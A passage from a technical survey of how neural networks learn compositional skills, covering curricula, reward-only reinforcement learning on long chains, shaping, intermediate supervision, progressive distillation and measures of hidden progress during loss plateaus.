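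Easy examples can also follow a different rule from hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets that equal one parity when few bits are $+1$ and another parity, of different bits, when many are. A network that starts on inputs with few $+1$ bits learns which bits are in the first parity, but this doesn't help it find the bits in the second, which it needs for uniform inputs. They proved that, for any fixed number of phases, noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of practical size fails to learn some target of this kind. They conjecture that changing the proportion of $+1$ bits continuously would work, because the network would then train on every kind of input.

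The effect of biased inputs can depend on how the network learns the parity. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), a one-layer transformer that predicts the answer directly can learn a biased parity in a single gradient step. But if it learns to compute the answer through intermediate steps, a stronger bias always makes training worse. Those steps already provide a signal on uniform inputs, so the bias isn't needed.

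### Looking ahead in a single pass

In Yao and colleagues' experiment with four-hop questions, training in stages on longer and longer chains worked much better than training on a random mixture. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, tested the same idea on pretrained language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B (about 600 million parameters). The model reads facts and rules about invented attributes and must give the next step of a proof without writing anything first. Two chains of rules may start from the same fact, but only one leads to the goal. The *lookahead* is the number of steps the model has to search before it can tell which chain to follow.

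The first stage of the curriculum used lookaheads from 1 to 8. When accuracy on recent training examples reached 98%, the maximum rose by 8. Each stage kept the easier examples so that the model would not forget them. The number of invented attributes also grew from stage to stage. The comparison model trained on the full range of lookaheads from the start, which makes this a test of order against mixture. The table shows how much computation each needed to reach 98% accuracy on new problems:

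| Longest lookahead | Curriculum ($10^{18}$ operations) | Mixture ($10^{18}$ operations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 66.5 | 82.8 | 1.25 |
| 112 | 74.3 | 140 | 1.89 |
| 128 | 81.8 | 186 | 2.27 |
| 256 | 259 | not reached | – |

At 256, the mixture levelled off at about 45% accuracy. Only 3% of its examples had a lookahead of 8 or less, whereas all of the examples in the curriculum's first stage did. Easy examples were therefore rare in the mixture, as they were in the parity experiments where order helped most.

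The growing set of attributes probably explains part of the saving. Huang and colleagues tried a curriculum that kept that set at full size and increased only the lookahead. After $100\times10^{18}$ operations, the model had completed the stage for a lookahead of 96 but not the one for 104. Training on the mixture took $106\times10^{18}$ operations for 104, so a curriculum over lookahead alone had little or no advantage at these lengths.

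The size of the stages also mattered. Training stalled at a lookahead of 128 when the maximum rose by 64 at a time, and at 192 when it rose by 32. With steps of 8 or 16, training reached 256. With steps of 1, it did not stall, but it had reached only 145 after $300\times10^{18}$ operations. A stage that is too large has the same problem as the mixture, while very small stages use computation on examples that add little.

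The limit in the paper's title is inferred from the shape of the progress curve. Each increase in lookahead took more computation than the last, and a curve that levels off fitted the results better than one that keeps rising. The fitted ceiling on lookahead was about 324 for pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, but only about 120 when the same model started from random weights. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the ceiling was 51, 82 and 235, respectively.

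These ceilings are extrapolations, and some are more certain than others. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was clearly close to a limit when it reached 75, since its last five steps took 42% of all the computation. Qwen3-0.6B was further from its fitted ceiling, and the curve predicted its later progress less accurately. The ceilings also apply only to this training method, and a different one might raise them.

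Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored higher after the curriculum than after the mixture on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. Each result came from a single training run.

### Parts and whole in the same prompt

The order of examples can also matter within a single prompt. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute $b^{a^x}$ modulo 59. The models had to infer $a$ and $b$ from examples. With $a=2$, $b=6$ and $x=3$, the first step gives $2^3=8$, and the second gives $6^8$, which is 4 modulo 59.

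Each curriculum prompt contained examples of $a^x$, then $b^x$, then the full task. The comparison model was trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight in the loss, but each of its prompts contained only one kind. On new combinations of $a$ and $b$, the curriculum model made fewer errors and could often solve the full task before any example of it appeared in the prompt.

The curriculum model also seemed to solve the task differently. Lee and colleagues could read the intermediate value $a^x$ out of its middle layers, but much less reliably out of the comparison model. When they gave the curriculum model single-step examples with the wrong $a$ and $b$, it failed on the full task, even after several correct examples of that task. A model trained on prompts with only four examples of each step and 16 of the full task improved slightly in this test. It had apparently learned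 to use both the steps and direct examples of the full task.

This experiment shows that a network can learn a different computation from the same examples when the parts come just before the whole. It also changes which examples appear together, so the difference may not be due to order alone.

### Why standard benchmarks show little benefit

Curricula have been disappointing on ordinary data. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They ordered the images from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random, and added them to the training set at different speeds. With normal training times, none of these orders was significantly better than ordinary training on all the images.

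Wu and colleagues also found that networks of the same type learn images in a similar order even when the images are presented at random. Easy images are common enough to train on from the start, so the network in effect learns from easy to hard without an imposed order. Easy-to-hard ordering did help when training was limited to 5% or less of the normal number of steps, or when some labels were wrong.

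Training on easier examples first does not always help with reasoning tasks when the model writes out its steps. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models, including Qwen3-0.6B, on arithmetic and logic problems with worked solutions. Easy-to-hard training was not consistently better than random order, even on problems harder than those in training.

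This is consistent with the lookahead experiment on the same model. A worked solution provides a separate training signal for each step, so the model doesn't have to learn one step before it can start learning the next. Qwen3-0.6B could also solve 66% of the hardest problems in one of the arithmetic training sets before fine-tuning, so there was no plateau to shorten. Mordig and colleagues note that a curriculum might still have changed the speed of learning, since they mainly compared final results.

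The best order can also depend on the model and on how researchers measure difficulty. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that easy-to-hard order sometimes worked better than hard-to-easy order in fine-tuning on mathematics, and sometimes worse.

Evidence from pretraining is mixed. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on text in order of difficulty did better than models trained on the same text in random order, so the benefit did not come only from selecting better text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models went through the same phases of training in random order and under three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. The curricula made training somewhat more stable in small models, but the difference was smaller in larger ones. Sorting the text by difficulty also changed when the models read each kind of source, so the experiment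 could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order.

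## Chains of steps rewarded only at the end

Most of the curricula described so far were for supervised learning, where every example includes the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the choices in rewarded attempts more likely. Language models often learn mathematics this way after pretraining, because a program can check the final answer. If the model is rewarded only when every step is right, an attempt with nine of ten steps right earns no more than an attempt with none.

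### How each step depends on the others

Suppose that a reward requires $T$ right steps and that each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The chance of any reward is then $p^T$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a million | 1 in $10^{15}$ |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

If step $t$ has its own probability $p_t$, the expected reward is the product of all of them, and its slope for one step is the product of the others:

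$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_t}\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_T)=\prod_{s\neq t}p_s .$$

With ten steps at 50%, this slope is 1/512, whereas it would be 1 if the other nine steps were already perfect. This is the product model with $T$ parts that start at $p$. If each probability starts at one half and rises at a rate equal to its slope, the earlier formula gives a wait of 32 units of time for ten steps and about 14,600 for twenty.

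Those waits assume exact slopes, but in practice a training program has to estimate the slopes from attempts that nearly all fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If every answer fails, the rewards are identical and the group has no effect on training. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 in 1,024, about one group in 128 contains a success.

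### A theory of shaping

Animal trainers avoid this problem by *shaping*, or teaching the components of a task before the whole task. A laboratory mouse might learn how to get water from a port before learning which light predicts the water. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) used a solvable model to work out when shaping saves time.

Each component task, or *primitive*, has a teacher with fixed weights and a student that learns its weights. Both are perceptrons, which output the sign of a weighted sum of their inputs. The student receives a random $d$-dimensional input and makes a binary choice, which is right if it matches the teacher's. After $T$ such choices, the student updates its weights only if all of them were right.

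Let $R$ be the alignment between the student's weights and the teacher's, from 0 at the start to 1. The chance $P$ of a right choice starts at one half and is about $\tfrac12+R/\pi$ while $R$ is small. Early learning follows

$$\frac{dR}{dt}\approx\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,P^{\,T-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of episodes divided by $d$. The factor $P^{T-1}$ is the chance that the other $T-1$ choices are right. Solving the equation gives a learning time of order

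$$\frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)},$$

which is 2 for four choices, about 11 for eight and about 102 for twelve, at a learning rate of 1. Apart from constants, this is the product model's wait for $T$ parts that start at one half.

The composite task adds up the outputs of $K$ primitives, weighted by how much each one matters, and takes the sign of the total. The student has to learn these context weights as well as the primitives. If it trains on the composite task directly, a primitive to which it initially gives little weight also receives little signal. For two primitives, the total time is about

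$$\frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)}\cdot\frac{1}{a_1^2+a_2^2},$$

where $a_k$ is the student's initial context weight for primitive $k$ times the correct one.

If the two primitives matter equally and the student's context weights are correct from the start, then $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$. Direct training then takes about as long as learning the two primitives one after the other, so shaping gains almost nothing. If the initial and correct context weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, split equally between the primitives, the formula predicts that direct training takes 32 times as long as learning one primitive. Learning both primitives first takes only twice as long as learning one, plus a comparatively short phase for combining them. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, shaping helped most when this initial alignment was poor and $T$ was large.

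In this model, shaping removes the extra delay from learning the primitives and their context weights together. The exponential delay remains, because each primitive still requires $T$ right choices before a reward. Shaping also made learning more robust to noise in the updates of the context weights. When the researchers added a moderate amount, the student that learned the primitives first succeeded while the directly trained one failed. Both failed when the updates of the primitives were very noisy.

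Direct training does have the advantage that partly learning one primitive speeds up learning the other, even though the two have nothing in common, because the student makes more right choices overall and earns more rewards. However, the model covers only weighted sums of independent primitives, not chains in which one step uses the result of another.

### Short chains among the long ones

For chains, shorter problems can have a much larger effect. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a transformer that sees the links of two chains, each with $m$ points, and a starting point on one of them. The transformer writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

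They proved that if every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in $m$. If a fixed share of examples starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow chains of any length in time proportional to $m^2$. The reason differs slightly from the one in the table above. An untrained model that starts far away almost certainly jumps to some distant point before it reaches an end, and is then equally likely to reach either one. It therefore earns a reward about half the time, but the reward carries almost no information about its steps.

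The theorem applies to a single layer of attention without softmax, and to a model that is already slightly more likely to step forward than back. It also excludes examples of intermediate length, though including them did no harm in experiments. Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15, the highest level, gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. An equal mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%. Training only on very simple problems was not enough for the model to do well at difficulty 15.

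### When a curriculum removes the exponential

A more general theorem covers reasoning that branches like a tree. In Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, the model makes $T$ choices in a row, each among roughly $n$ options, and then has to choose to stop. An untrained model picks the whole correct path with a probability of about $n^{-(T+1)}$. The first right choice therefore raises the expected reward by only a tiny amount, and detecting a difference of size $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are

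$$\text{direct: at least } n^{2T+2},\qquad \text{curriculum: at most } (T+1)\,n^2 .$$

The theorem covers two curricula. One stops the model after one step, then after two, and so on, and rewards the correct intermediate result. The other gives the model the correct beginning of a solution and shortens this hint at each stage. In both, the model has only one new choice to learn per stage, so the difference to detect is about $1/n$ instead of $n^{-(T+1)}$.

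A curriculum helps only if four conditions hold. The model must already be able to carry out each operation, so training only has to teach it which inputs to use. It must give all the options at a step comparable probabilities, since no curriculum can reward a choice the model never makes. A checker must be able to score partial solutions of every length, which in practice requires someone to know the intermediate results. Finally, each stage must be only moderately harder than the one before, because the curriculum saves little if one stage contains most of the difficulty.

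Bu and colleagues tested the theorem on a parity of three bits out of eight, which the model computed step by step. Both curricula succeeded with 76 samples, whereas direct training needed about 1.6 million. The gains were much smaller when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on more realistic problems. In Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, the model solved 5.2% of problems on the first attempt after direct training and 9.4% after either curriculum. On the MATH benchmark, it solved 7.0% on the first attempt after direct training, 9.0% after the curriculum that increased depth, and 4.3% after the curriculum with hints. Before this training, the model almost never solved these problems on the first attempt, but it solved about 22% of the Countdown problems and 19% of the MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts. Direct training therefore had some successes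 to learn from, which may be why the curricula helped less.

### Training cost and proof depth

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the cost grows with the length of the chain. They gave the language model Qwen3-4B a set of facts and rules, and asked which of four statements followed from them. Only the final choice earned a reward. For each proof depth $D$, they counted the reinforcement learning steps until the model reached 90% accuracy. The count grew as a power of $D$, and the exponent depended on which problems the model trained on:

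| Training problems | Exponent | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth increases during training | 1.33 | 2.5 times as many steps |
| All depths up to $D$, mixed | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Only depth $D$ | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

These exponents are for rules that can join several conditions with "and". In the richest logic tested, which also had "or", "not" and "for all", the curriculum made less difference: the exponent was 2.30 with the curriculum and 2.60 with the mixture.

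Training on only the hardest problems therefore took many training steps, but not exponentially many, which seems to contradict the two theorems. This is probably because the pretrained model was already fairly reliable at single steps. At 99% accuracy per step, even a chain of 50 steps usually succeeds. The range of depths was also limited, and counting training steps ignores the extra computation for longer answers. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model began to write long chains of reasoning at a similar stage of training for every depth under the curriculum, but later and less predictably without it. Even the models trained on the deepest proofs fell to chance accuracy on proofs about three times as deep as those they were trained on.

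The difficulty of a chain depends on how its steps are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. For example, $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ and $a+b\times(c+d)$ both need three operations, but the two additions in the first are independent, while each operation after the first in the second uses the previous result. During training, models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones.

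### Learning the parts before the rewards

A model can also learn the component skills by supervised training and leave only their combination to reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* tested this with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and invented biographies. The atomic skills were recalling facts from the model's weights and reading new facts from the prompt, and composite questions needed both. Before any reinforcement learning, accuracy on composite questions was as follows:

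| Supervised training on | Familiar chains of relations | New combinations | Relations new to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic questions | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Composite questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning then helped the model with atomic training much more than the model without it. In the fairest comparison, both models trained on the same number of supervised examples with the same numbers of hops, then did reinforcement learning on the same set of about 90,000 composite questions. The model that had started with atomic questions did better at every amount of supervised data, even with only about 18,000 examples.

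After full atomic training, 12,800 composite examples were enough to match the average accuracy of supervised training on all 181,000. The atomic training itself used about 91,000 examples, which reduces the overall saving.

The initial success rate can't fully explain these results. Some models had trained on a small share of the composite questions and began reinforcement learning at about the same accuracy as the atomic model, but gained almost nothing from it. Models with only one of the two atomic skills didn't generalize well either. It seems to matter which attempts are rewarded, since rewarding a memorized chain doesn't teach a model to join facts in a new way.

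Reinforcement learning on the parts alone is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after such training, but mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that rewarding sequences of operations improved performance on the sequences and generally preserved or improved performance on the single operations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems also helped with chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of these chains, compared with 40% after training on unlinked problems.

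### New combinations or more frequent ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtook them when $k$ was large. It concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions.

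For long chains, this test can mislead in the other direction. If a base model gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain in about 6 of a million attempts, so all 1,024 attempts would almost always fail. Raising each step's success rate to 90% raises the whole chain's to 35%. The ability would look new, although training had only made the model three times as likely to get each step right. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* found a gap that lasted up to 512 attempts, but for long chains, a lasting gap at large $k$ is weaker evidence of a new mechanism than it seems.

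Experiments that control what the model knew beforehand provide better evidence, but their results conflict. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a language model individual functions that transform strings. Reinforcement learning then enabled the model to apply new combinations of these functions, including longer combinations than it had trained on. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the model knew only the individual functions.

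Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found the opposite with linked arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Otherwise, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. This may be partly because the reinforcement learning included no chains of two, which would have been the easiest way to earn a first reward. The atomic questions in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* already contained chains of two to five facts, so that model had practised chaining and only had to learn to combine two sources of facts.

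*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), gives the most detailed account of what such training adds. They pretrained a small transformer on single symbol replacements, such as changing "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. Answers had a length limit, and on the harder problems even the shortest sequence of single replacements exceeded it. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with rewards could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

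Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step. Training first made the single replacements more reliable. Much later, the model began to merge several replacements into one, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems. Training the model to copy its own successful answers worked less well, because it also learned any invalid steps they contained. GRPO tends to suppress such steps because it compares successes with failures on the same problem.

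These shortcuts were new as single steps, although the model built them from rules it already knew. The model could also earn rewards before it had learned any shortcut, because 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve by single replacements within the length limit.

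## Intermediate targets and other auxiliary signals

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which of a model's steps were right. A model can still train on the full problems with an added signal for the parts, such as the correct intermediate results, the predictions of another network, or a loss on an inner layer. A component then gets a gradient even if the components it works with aren't working yet.

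### One loss for each step of a parity

Suppose that four of 50 input bits are hidden. With the bits written as $\pm1$, the training data can include partial products as well as the label $y$:

$$u_1=x_1x_2,\qquad u_2=x_3x_4,\qquad y=u_1u_2 .$$

In the same way, a parity of $k$ bits becomes $k-1$ steps with two inputs each, and each step has its own term in the loss. When four of 50 bits are hidden and only the final label is given, the right set of four is one of 230,300. Adding the partial products as targets reduces the task to finding three pairs: one among the 50 bits for $u_1$, one among 51 values for $u_2$ (since $u_1$ is now available too), and one among 52 for $y$. That makes $1{,}225+1{,}275+1{,}326=3{,}826$ candidates. For 32 hidden bits out of 64, the number of candidates falls from about $1.8\times10^{18}$ to 96,751.

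Each of these steps is still a small parity, with no credit for finding only one of its two inputs. A running product ($x_1$, then $x_1x_2$, then $x_1x_2x_3$, then $y$) is even easier to learn. If the network can use the previous product at each step, it needs to find only one more bit per step, so there are about 200 candidates in total.

The loss on $u_1$ doesn't depend on any later step, so the network can learn the first step before the others. If the training sequence also contains the correct $u_1$ and $u_2$, the network can learn the last step before it can compute $u_1$ and $u_2$ itself. Giving the network the correct earlier results at every step during training is called *teacher forcing*. At test time, the network has to use its own results.

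### Theorems about supervised steps

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) were the first to prove that intermediate labels can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. They put the correct partial results into both the input and the loss. With these labels, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, learns the parity of half its $n$ input bits in a number of updates polynomial in $n$. Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

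The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, if the data include the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone.

Teacher forcing could fail at test time, when the network builds on its own mistakes. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 31 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, that chance is at most 3.1%, as long as the test problems resemble the training problems. The proof needs very wide networks in the lazy regime, but an experiment with a transformer the size of BERT-base gave a similar result. On 32-bit inputs, the transformer learned easily with the intermediate labels but did not learn at all in over two million training steps without them.

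Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved two theorems about a one-layer transformer that repeatedly processes its own output and is trained with a loss on every intermediate result. With teacher forcing and slightly more than $n^2$ examples, the network finds the inputs to every step in one gradient update. Without teacher forcing, it learns one level of the tree of partial products at a time, so learning takes $\log_2 k$ updates, or five for 32 hidden bits. The second theorem also requires a filter that blocks each level until the level below produces useful results. In the earlier table's terms, the intermediate targets make the parts ordered, and adding teacher forcing makes them independent.

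They compared four versions of training on 64-bit inputs with 32 hidden bits:

| What the loss covers | Earlier results that the network receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Its own | No learning |
| Every step | Its own | Some steps improved, but final answers stayed at chance |
| Every step | Its own, with the filter | Learned level by level |
| Every step | The correct ones | Learned the whole task |

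The network in the first row also went through 31 steps before answering, so having intermediate steps was not enough without a loss on them. The experiment makes each step easy, though, because the function that multiplies two bits is built in and the network only has to learn where to attend.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, also supervised every step, using the running product and teacher forcing, but counted examples instead of updates. When the number of hidden bits, $k$, is slightly below $n$, a one-layer transformer needs only about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Without the intermediate steps, the number of examples grows exponentially with $k$ if training uses limited memory and a fixed number of passes through the data. Unlike the lower bound for statistical query learners, this one doesn't rely on imprecise gradients.

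The order of learning in the proof resembles that of an induction head. The output layers first learn which bit matters at each step, then attention focuses on that bit, and finally the output layers learn the exact rule. In experiments with 100 input bits, a one-layer, one-head transformer learned parities of 20 to 100 bits from the running products. Without them, it could not learn parities of even four hidden bits from ten million examples. Repeating a small data set helped, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but much less than the running products did. With six hidden bits out of 20, most networks learned within 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, compared with five passes when the data included the running products.

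### Learning from an unfinished teacher

The signal for the parts can also come from another network. In *distillation*, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's predictions. Normally the teacher has finished training, but in *progressive distillation* the student learns from a series of checkpoints saved during the teacher's training.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, explain why learning from a half-trained teacher can help with parity. A perfect teacher outputs the parity itself, which is uncorrelated with each individual bit, so the student faces the original problem. A half-trained teacher makes mistakes that depend on the hidden bits, so its predictions correlate with each hidden bit separately, and the student can find the bits one at a time.

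In their experiment, six of 100 bits were hidden. The teacher had 50,000 neurons and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy rose sharply between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, and its correlations with single hidden bits appeared during this rise and then faded. The student trained for a million steps on one intermediate checkpoint and then on the finished teacher. It reached 100% accuracy with the checkpoint from 10.2 million steps, but not with those from 9.7 or 10.8 million. The researchers gave the student little more than the teacher's top answer, so the benefit didn't come from the teacher's degree of confidence.

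They also proved that a suitable intermediate checkpoint reduces the number of examples needed from about $n^{k-1}$ to about $2^k n^2$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the final error. For this experiment's $n$ and $k$, the number falls from ten billion to 640,000. The proof covers training with large batches, while the experiment used one example at a time.

The teacher still has to get through its own plateau, so the method saves time only for later networks. Choosing the checkpoint can also be hard. On a classification task built from several parities, the signals for different parities appeared at different times, and the student needed two checkpoints from the period when the teacher was improving rapidly.

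Progressive distillation also helped with language-like data. A teacher with 32 attention heads per layer and a student with eight were trained to fill in missing symbols in sentences from an artificial grammar. The best single checkpoint for teaching the student came after 1,000 of the teacher's 8,000 steps, when the teacher's predictions depended most on the missing symbol's closest neighbours. Students learned faster from a series of checkpoints than from the finished teacher, but the advantage shrank with longer training. Progressive distillation also improved the accuracy of a four-head student trained to predict missing words in Wikipedia and books. Short-range patterns are a plausible counterpart to single bits here, but they are also useful by themselves, so these results are weaker evidence about parts that are useful only together.

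### Losses on inner layers

An intermediate target can train a hidden layer without the model writing out the intermediate result. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tested this on products of two four-digit numbers. Two-layer and 12-layer transformers trained only on the answers each got fewer than 1% of products completely right. They learned the first and last digits but stayed on a plateau for the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carries.

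The missing intermediate result is the running sum for each digit. In $12\times34=408$, the sum for the tens is $2\times3+1\times4=10$. Only its last digit, 0, appears in the answer, while the 1 carries over to the hundreds. Bai and colleagues added a loss that trained two second-layer attention heads to encode these sums. The two-layer transformer then reached 99% accuracy and computed the partial products much as a model did after training on written steps that were gradually removed.

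A much simpler target can help with two-hop questions. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* found that networks can represent a bridge entity and still fail to use it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) suggests one reason: nothing in the training data requires an entity's representation as an output to match its representation as an input. Adding sequences in which the network repeats an entity restored two-hop reasoning on combinations where it had failed completely.

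Inner losses can also replace the joint training signal, which is riskier. In greedy local learning, each block of layers trains on its own prediction loss and gets no gradient from the blocks above. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that this still does worse than ordinary training. It also reports that making the first block predict the token after next, in addition to the next token, improved the model slightly, but giving every inner block this extra target in a four-block model made it worse. This may be because later blocks have few layers above them to use the broader information, so the extra target hurts them more than it helps.

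### Rewarding an attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues found that supplying the right attention pattern outright can eliminate a plateau. A gentler method adds a loss for deviating from a chosen pattern. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020) did this with RoBERTa in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*. In every layer, they guided one head towards the previous token, one towards the next token, and several others towards the first token of the text. They reduced the weight of this loss to zero during training.

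The guided models began to improve almost immediately, while the ordinary ones had a long plateau. After a day of training on English, a 16-layer model had a loss of 2.5 with guidance and 6.5 without. In five of nine combinations of language and model size, only the guided model converged.

Guidance may simply have made deep models easier to train, so this comparison doesn't show that previous-token heads were the missing part. Most guided heads attended to the first token, which is hardly a step in a computation, and the ordinary models were very sensitive to the learning rate. However, of the patterns tested separately, the previous-token and next-token patterns contributed most.

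An auxiliary signal that is too strong can interfere with the main task. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to match both a teacher's tokens and its attention. The average score was 34.0 when the attention loss had half the weight of the token loss, and 31.8 when it had twice the weight. Supervising only the last layer worked better than supervising the last two or three.

### Unknown steps, unused parts and unstable chains

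The main drawback of intermediate targets is that someone must know the right steps. A program can compute them for parity or multiplication, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their running-sum loss works only for their task. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could give a similar exponential advantage. By a rough count, even one label may help a lot with a small parity. Eight hidden bits out of 50 could be any of about 537 million sets. If the data also include the product of four of the hidden bits, the network can first find those four among 230,300 sets, then find the set of five inputs containing that product and the other four bits among about 2.3 million.

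A target can also train something that the final computation doesn't use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same eight-layer transformer with a loss either at every position or only at the answer. The first token received 31.6% of attention with the loss at every position and 4.9% with the loss only at the answer, but the model retrieved the right answer about equally often (32.0% and 33.3% of the time, respectively). The extra targets therefore increased attention to the first token without improving retrieval. With only three runs per condition and such low accuracy, the experiment can't show whether this attention pattern would interfere with a working retrieval circuit.

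A network that learns a single step perfectly may still fail when it has to repeat that step. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained six kinds of network on single steps of binary multiplication, starting from random intermediate states. All six learned to predict the next state perfectly, but five, including the transformers, failed completely when they had to apply the step repeatedly to longer numbers. The sixth, a 321-parameter network that updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours, multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly after training on numbers of up to six bits. The bound of Wies and colleagues doesn't rule out such failures, because the longer numbers differ from the training data.

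Adding supervised steps to the training data can even make long chains less accurate at first. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a simplified attention model that learns from the successive steps of a linear regression algorithm and is then run for more steps than in training. When each context contains 0.625 regression examples per input dimension, the model learns the correct step only if the training data contain more than 1.6 supervised steps per input dimension, not counting the first step of each chain. With less supervision, it can learn a step that looks nearly right but magnifies earlier errors with each repetition, and adding supervision can increase the long-run error before eliminating it. They saw the same behaviour in experiments with ordinary softmax attention.

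## Detecting progress while the loss is flat

A flat loss curve doesn't show whether a network is slowly building a skill or will never learn it, so researchers use other measurements to tell the two apart. In the product model with five weights, for example, the loss hardly moves while each weight grows from 0.1 to 0.2. But if we set four of the weights to 1 and recalculate the loss, it falls from 0.405 to 0.320 over the same period.

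Reddy's four measures for induction heads and the largest weight change in Barak and colleagues' parity networks are progress measures of this kind. Other methods differ mainly in how much a researcher must already know about the skill or the circuit behind it.

### Flat accuracy and flat loss

Some steady improvements look sudden because the score gives no partial credit, as with Okawa and colleagues' image generators. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument, mostly about models of different sizes.

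Suppose a model choosing between two answers raises the probability of the right one from 10% to 49%. It still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays at zero, but its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.71. Gopalani and Hu saw a mild form of this when they trained a small transformer to repeat the first token of its input and found a short plateau in accuracy but no noticeable one in the loss.

This argument can't explain the plateaus in parity or induction, where the loss itself is flat. The loss falls when the probability of the right answer rises even slightly, so a flat loss means the predictions have hardly improved. Any progress must be in parts of the network that don't yet affect the output.

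In grokking, the network already gets every training example right, so the training loss measures only its confidence, as *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out. The loss on new examples is a better measure of progress.

### Measures built from a known circuit

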